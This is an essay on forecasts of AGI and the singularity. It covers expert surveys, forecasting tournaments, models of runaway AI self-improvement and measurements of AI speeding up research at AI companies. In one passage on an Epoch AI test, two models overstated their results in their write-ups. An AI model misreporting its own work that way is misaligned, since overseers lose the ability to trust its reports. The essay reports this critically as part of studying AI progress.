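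The wording of the question affected researchers' forecasts more than a year of news did. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

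Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why people put it later. People may have pictured more physical work when they thought about occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Those who got the occupation question had also just considered surgeons, truck drivers and other specific jobs, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Only the task question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

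A smaller change in the question's format also made a large difference. Half the researchers named the year by which the chance of success would reach 50 percent, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods, such as ten, twenty and fifty years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years.

Grace and colleagues assigned the two question formats at random, so both groups had seen the same progress in AI and had, on average, the same hopes. Neither the data nor desire can therefore account for the 17-year difference between their answers. A researcher who had calculated a date, for example from the growth of computing power, would have given about the same answer in either format. Many researchers apparently had no firm estimate and made one up on the spot, starting from whatever the question suggested. Hope or fear can also more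 easily influence such people, although the survey by Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign that hope had done so.

The answers still have some value. In 2023, every version of the question showed opinion moving toward earlier dates. Even the 34-year wait was shorter than the 37 years from the two formats combined in 2022. Repeated surveys with fixed wording can show whether researchers expect AI sooner than they used to, but a single date from one of them, such as 2047, shouldn't carry much weight.

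### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel since 2025. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. One early question asked what share of the panel would later agree that AI had progressed at a certain pace, but the institute's report presented the answers as the chance that AI would progress at that pace. The two can differ, since someone who is 90 percent sure that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it fast. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute revised the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

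In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters to forecast AGI. It defined AGI as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the typical expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

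AGI has an 80 percent chance of happening at all and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. On those figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in the second half of the 2050s. That is surprisingly late compared with the five years that forecasters on Metaculus expected, perhaps partly because the institute defines AGI strictly.

The panel's short-range forecasts already looked slow before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

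Some experts have since moved their dates much closer. In November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. But news reports favour people who have changed their minds dramatically, so another survey would be better evidence of what most experts think.

### Who underestimated AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress.

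| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts did better on AI, but they were not better forecasters overall. On questions about green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 60 times as much as the plants actually captured, and superforecasters 32 times. In both fields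 the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which fits Tichy's finding that specialists are optimistic about their own technology. In AI, the more optimistic forecasts happened to be closer.

Across the resolved questions, the typical participant did no better than a rule that continued the existing trend. This gives some support to forecasters who extrapolate, at least over two or three years. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than the typical participant's, but not clearly more accurate than the rule.

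Good short-range forecasters did not agree about the long run. The institute found almost no relation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about dangers to humanity by 2100, so we can't use accuracy so far to decide which long-range view of AI to trust. The tournament's next useful date is 2030. One of its questions is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

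Newer forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and AI experts were somewhat too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too fast, since what they expected in six months mostly took between six and eighteen. Todd has a position to defend, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he rates his own forecasts as too slow. Some forecasts from outside the companies have been too fast. In a July update to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that progress on measurable trends had been about three-quarters as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

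These results count against the suspicion that short-range AI forecasts are mostly hype. The people with the largest stakes were more accurate than neutral forecasters with excellent records. Their inside knowledge may have outweighed their bias, or their bias may have happened to match a period of unusually fast progress. Eighteen months is too short to tell which, and much too short to show how accurate they would be about a date such as 2045.

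### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Very few researchers have waited decades to score forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and scored them in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession.

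Tetlock and colleagues graded the 25-year forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | New nuclear powers | Changed borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
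| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The same average chance for every country | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The specialists in nuclear weapons did well. On average they gave a 72 percent chance to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. Other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the same chance, even though Tetlock and colleagues calculated that chance afterwards from what had happened, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. Specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than other forecasters, and accuracy on borders declined about two and a half times as fast as accuracy on nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead.

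So forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless, but the conditions here were favourable. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and describe the period as placid. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters in 1997 could look up which governments had tried to build a nuclear bomb, but a singularity has never happened, so there is no record of how often one follows from conditions like ours.

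The nuclear war forecasts in the same study are a closer comparison, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. Specialists thought a nuclear attack less likely than other forecasters did, and they scored better because none took place. They would have scored worse if one had. The same applies to the singularity. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1 percent chance every year and another gives it 5 percent. The first scores better in each of twenty uneventful years. If the singularity comes in the twenty-first year, his Brier scores add up to 0.98 and his rival's to 0.95. Lower is better, so he loses his whole lead in one year. Until then, good scores can't show which of them is right.

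In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for better evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and found that we can learn very little from past ones. The Open Philanthropy review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Deep Blue might fit that description, but it is also possible that no machine did by then. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. For example, one predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the count depends on where each city's boundaries are drawn.

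Even the clear forecasts rarely came with a stated level of confidence, so if half of them came true, we can't tell whether the forecasters had judged the odds well or been overconfident. There was usually no simpler method to compare the forecasts with, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because even the best-known projects seem never to have checked their predictions afterward.

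Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had several of the same problems. He could not find any large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided them. There is therefore no good study to support either the critics' claim that predictions decades ahead always fail or the enthusiasts' claim that the best forecasters can predict that far ahead.

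## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A forecaster who extends a trend must assume that its causes will continue. Since about 2025, researchers have been able to test the supposed cause of the singularity more directly. Good argued that machines would take over the work of designing machines. AI companies now give much of that work to AI, so they and outsiders can measure how much AI does and whether it speeds up progress. There is now fairly good evidence that it does. Whether this speed-up will cause further speed-ups depends on the returns to research, which are much harder to measure.

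### The condition for runaway progress

Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI, and let A be AI's capability, measured by how much research it can do in a year on a given set of computers. Suppose that each doubling of E brings r doublings of A. With suitable units, A = E^r. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire them. If AI does all of it, the effort added each year is proportional to A:

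dE/dt = A = E^r, which gives dA/dt = rA^(2 − 1/r)

This is the general growth equation that Sandberg discussed, with an exponent of 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 whenever r is above 1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, rA^(1 − 1/r), which is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/r) when A doubles. Each doubling therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go as follows.

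| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 4 times | 350,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 5 | 0.57 times | 2.3 years |

If r is 1.25, even infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total, though physical limits would end the series first. If r is 0.8, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires r to stay above 1 long enough for machines to far surpass people. The value of r can change along the way, and it presumably falls as the best ideas run out.

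### Thorstad's case against

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He points out that the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He thinks its supporters have offered too little evidence for such a strong claim, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

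Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They calculated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per researcher had halved about every 13 years.

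Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, where the slowest unavoidable step limits the speed of the whole project. For example, a research project might take ten months, with eight spent on thinking and programming and two on waiting for experiments to run. An infinitely fast thinker would still need two months, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

His other main reason is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but performance at many tasks has risen only by steady amounts. Chess programs, for example, have gained a roughly constant number of rating points for each doubling of computing power. If intelligence works the same way, even explosive growth in computing power would raise it only gradually.

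The figures from Bloom and colleagues support Thorstad less than they seem to. An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, and in the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold, though 5 is probably too high because a count of researchers leaves out the rising cost of chip factories. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, but if chips had been doing the research, their improvement would have more than made up for it. For the whole American economy, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third. Because r varies so much between fields, it has to be estimated for AI specifically.

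The argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown whether ratings or odds are closer to measuring what matters for self-improvement, which is how much useful research a system gets done. Bottlenecks are the most serious of Thorstad's objections, because the computing power needed for experiments is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck in AI research.

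### Estimates for AI software

Published estimates of r for software fall both above and below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, where researchers had found ways to train equally good programs with less computing. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 0.6 times as long at the top. They thought full automation had about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten.

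These estimates come from periods when companies were hiring more researchers and buying more computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI say the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve on them. A company could, for instance, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and see how much their results differ.

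Computing power matters because a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. They might get round this by choosing better experiments or learning from smaller ones, and every gain in efficiency would let them run more experiments on the same hardware. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and the largest models keep growing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power. The same data supported both sides, since labour could replace computing power quite easily in their basic model but hardly at all when they allowed for the growing size of leading-edge experiments.

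A common compromise is to suppose that both inputs always help and neither is indispensable. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of AI research might be roughly proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If AI supplied all the labour while the number of chips stayed fixed, progress would keep accelerating only if 0.55 times r were above 1, so r would have to be above about 1.82. Most of the range Davidson and Houlden considered plausible is below that. The exponents are educated guesses, but any real dependence on computing power raises the threshold.

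### How long a task AI can finish

Theory leaves the question open, so researchers have turned to measuring what AI can do. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software task a model can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to predict the record on this measure. The usual version requires a model to succeed half the time, rather than 80 percent of the time.

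At the start of 2026 the record was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had by then moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks a new model reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too low, though the new figure had a wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

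METR added longer tasks and published new results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, or the length of tasks that AI can finish, now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written when the faster pace first became clear, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise spending on a newer form of training so quickly, but it has not slowed yet.

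However, the difficulty of a task for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress could therefore be accelerating even though the line on METR's chart looks straight, because the more recent gains were harder.

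Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above that trend. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the index can show whether progress is faster than before but not whether AI has become twice as capable. It is also a poor measure of how useful a model is for office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two top-scoring models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

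### What agents do inside the companies

The companies' own records show a similar gap between tests and daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the tasks that its researchers give to AI agents, programs that work through a job on their own. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers still found them worth as much as $23,000 a day in computing.

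A success rate of about half on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon far shorter than METR's figure of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at the stricter standard of 80 percent success, METR's trend implies a time horizon 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

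Real tasks are messier than test tasks, which probably explains most of the difference. OpenAI's figures also depend on what its researchers delegate. The success rate will understate the improvement if they hand over harder work as agents improve, and it will overstate the agents' ability if they hand over only what they expect to go well. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read "a working week" literally, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled, since the success rate on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months.

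### From more code to faster research

AI agents can complete many tasks without making research much faster, because researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for the results. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how that might affect research.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, an eightfold increase in code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work are poor substitutes. Researchers would then have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so they must have become enormously faster at coding to produce eight times as much code. The estimate stays between about 2.6 and 3.1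 over a wide range of assumptions.

More lines of code may not mean more useful code, though. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. He also mentions colleagues who now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's best guess is that AI makes each researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

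Applying Greenblatt's formula to the original 2.8 gives a speed-up of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, in research as a whole. So an eightfold increase in code corresponds to less than a twofold increase in progress. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that its acceleration from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

When Anthropic asked researchers in March how much AI had raised their output, the typical answer was fourfold. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. If people can misjudge timed work they have just finished, hope could also distort their forecasts.

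When METR tried to repeat the experiment, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of the tasks without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who were running several agents at once. METR (2026) believes that AI now speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

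### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measurement of a whole company's progress dates from November 2026. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, including data on unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

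The table gives the main figures, following Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
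| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

For the singularity debate, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa had reached nearly the same number in July from lines of code. Both estimates have wide ranges, so their agreement is partly luck,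 but they start from different data.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes METR's estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it relies on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

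In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, with its Mythos model, and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend. He also reports that Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which was too low.

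Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up its work. A company that has just sold shares to the public gains from appearing to advance quickly. But Anthropic's own safety policy imposes extra obligations if the acceleration is large enough, which is a reason to report a small one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the risk report had understated the acceleration, which is the opposite of the error that hype would produce.

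### Research without an answer key

Nearly all the evidence of acceleration concerns tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies improve their models largely by rewarding them for correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics but badly for questions such as which line of research to pursue next, and AI would need to do both kinds of work to improve itself.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of the second kind. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one they had never seen, which human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer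 models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had succeeded, and nobody counted the human ideas that had failed. A typical researcher with the same budget and a few weeks might not have managed 15 percent either. The test also covered only one method, so it shows that these models could not reliably replace good researchers, but not how far behind the models were.

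Other tests of open-ended work gave similar results. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two research questions from start to finish. They managed the engineering, but expert reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

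METR's findings at Anthropic agree with this. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers there spoke of "signs of life". People are therefore still involved in the research, so the condition on r, which assumes that AI does all of it, does not yet fully apply.

### How long a speed-up lasts

A company can double its pace of progress without being anywhere near a runaway. Suppose that Greenblatt's formula holds, that AI does all the research and that r is 0.9. The labour exponent times r is then about 0.5. Each year's new computing power brings some progress directly. That progress makes the AI researchers better, which brings half as much progress again, and this brings a further quarter, then an eighth. The total comes to twice the original amount:

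1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Progress would settle at twice its former pace and stay there for as long as computing power kept growing at the same rate. With an r of 1.4, the product is 0.77, and progress would settle at a little over four times its former pace. The sum has no limit only if r is at least 1.82, because each round then adds at least as much as the one before.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with an explosion, a permanent but steady speed-up, or a temporary one. We can't infer r from it, because people still do part of the work and the pace may not have settled. A single measurement of the pace is unlikely to reveal whether it is about to change, but several in a row would help if the pace kept rising while computing power grew no faster than before. Mowshowitz reports that estimates based on Anthropic's index rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 in the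 latest update, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

In a loop that stays below the threshold, progress also depends on continued growth in computing power. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year. At that rate, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, which is more than any company can expect to buy. If growth in computing power fell by half, the pace of progress would eventually fall by half too. In a loop above the threshold, better software could keep progress accelerating on the chips already installed. If chip purchases do slow down, that would be an unusually good test of which loop we are in.

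*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence from Anthropic offers no guidance beyond that year, and the material the company removed includes the analysis behind METR's view. Mowshowitz calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Extending the speed-up that far is again an extrapolation, this time from about one year of data.

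### Whether institutions set the pace

Even if AI did rapidly accelerate its own development, the rest of society might not keep up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials that take years.

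They treat such delays as things to study and, where possible, shorten, since governments could redesign the approval process and researchers could replace some trials with computer simulations. They reject both the idea that a superintelligence would simply overcome these obstacles and the wish to preserve every existing institution as it is.

This argument is about society and applies only partly inside an AI company. A company that uses its own models to improve them doesn't need clinical trials or new customers, but it does need chips, electricity and permission to build, which other institutions supply at their own speed. These requirements limit the supply of computing power, so they would matter much more if labour cannot replace computing power. A government could also restrict the work directly.

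Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that self-improvement is as close as the forecasts suggest, because they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. The tests by Epoch AI and METR confirm the gap. It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because hardly anyone has yet run the same open-ended test on successive generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to do so through a new research organisation they announced in the same essay. They too have a stake in the answer, because the organisation is founded on the view that bottlenecks matter, but a repeated test could prove them wrong.

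How much their view matters depends on the definition of the singularity. Good's intelligence explosion could take place in a few data centres while hospitals, courts and building sites worked much as before. Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with machines by 2045, would require medical devices that regulators had approved and surgeons had learned to implant. A forecaster who derives that date from the pace of AI research alone leaves out the time that clinical trials take.

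## How to judge a long-range forecast

Readers don't have to be experts to notice that a forecast leaves out something important, such as clinical trials. They can ask the same few questions about any forecast, hopeful or sceptical. Most of these questions come from the paper in which Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives.

### What would prove it wrong

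A forecast that fits every possible future doesn't help anyone prepare. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 can be checked as worded. Schmidhuber's idea that history converges around 2040 would need much rewording first, because readers have to decide for themselves which events would count as convergence.

Even philosophical arguments may have testable implications. No performance by a machine can refute Searle's Chinese room argument. But Armstrong and Sotala point out that if Searle is right, a machine built from a modified human brain should be more likely to seem conscious than one that runs ordinary algorithms, because seeming conscious is easier for something that is conscious.

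Rewording a claim can also show that it rules out very little. One argument against AI is that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. Even if that is true, a machine could still beat every person in every situation a person will ever meet. The rewording has to be fair, because it is easy to make an opponent's claim more extreme than he meant it and then refute that version.

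A forecast should also give a probability with its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some but not all of Anthropic's statements implied a chance above 50 percent. The post predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly false by the middle of 2027, and readers can check both predictions then.

### Cause, trend or authority

If a forecast rests on a cause, readers can check whether that cause still holds. Von Foerster's population forecast, for example, needed families to stay large. Readers get less warning when a forecast rests on a trend, because people can extend a trend without knowing what drives it. If a forecast rests only on authority, readers can examine only the forecaster. Many forecasts mix all three. Kurzweil combines a causal theory with Moore's law, a trend, but Armstrong and Sotala think the main evidence for his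 theory is his own expertise.

Arguments often depend on an unstated assumption. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because every sufficiently powerful consistent formal system has a true statement that it cannot prove but people can see is true. His argument assumes that a working computer program is a perfect reasoner that draws every conclusion its rules allow. Real programs, like people, make mistakes and overlook things. Once someone states the assumption, the two sides can debate it instead of the whole future of AI.

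### Changing the numbers and changing history

A reader can learn a lot about a forecast by changing its numbers one at a time. One method used by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, needs only three numbers. In an August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, his research group, he estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast. He thought the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mean AI could do all the coding. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's speed without AI, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

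Raising the target from 20-fold to 32-fold, the figure in his group's full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. Lowering the present speed-up to 1.04-fold, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, delays it by nearly two years. Measuring the present speed-up more accurately would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the target.

Armstrong and Sotala also suggest slightly changing some part of history that the model leaves out, and asking whether the model would still have worked. Hanson's sequence of growth modes, for example, leaves out religion. Someone who believes that Protestantism was both a historical accident and essential to the industrial revolution can't also accept that the revolution was due when it came. This shows what else Hanson has to believe, though it doesn't refute him. Armstrong found that Hanson's model conflicted with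 many plausible views of history, whereas Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

### Interim predictions and hidden names

A forecast for 2045 is easier to judge before then if it also predicts what should happen next year. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a simple way to use such short-term predictions. A forecaster writes down a detailed sequence of events with dates, later measures how fast events are following it, and adjusts the remaining dates to match. If events no longer follow the sequence, the forecaster needs a new one.

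The last check is to hide the author's name. When that isn't possible, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the argument came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the argument becomes more or less convincing, the reader has been judging the person. This guards against both the genetic fallacy and undue respect for famous people. Experts may still deserve some extra trust for judgement they can't fully put into words, but only in fields where experts judge well.

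### When experts do well

Psychologists have studied tasks ranging from forecasting the weather to choosing shares to learn which ones experts do well. Armstrong and Sotala summarise the findings in a table of ten conditions. The last column below shows how each condition applies to AI forecasting in 2026.

| Experts do well when | Experts do badly when | Forecasting AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
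| What they study stays the same | It keeps changing | Changes faster than ever |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Some of each |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | Still disagree |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | Better for next year's test scores |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Test scores repeat, a singularity doesn't |
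| They get feedback | They get none | Within weeks for test scores |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible | Partly possible |
| They can split the problem into parts | They can't | Modellers now do |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare | Several public models |

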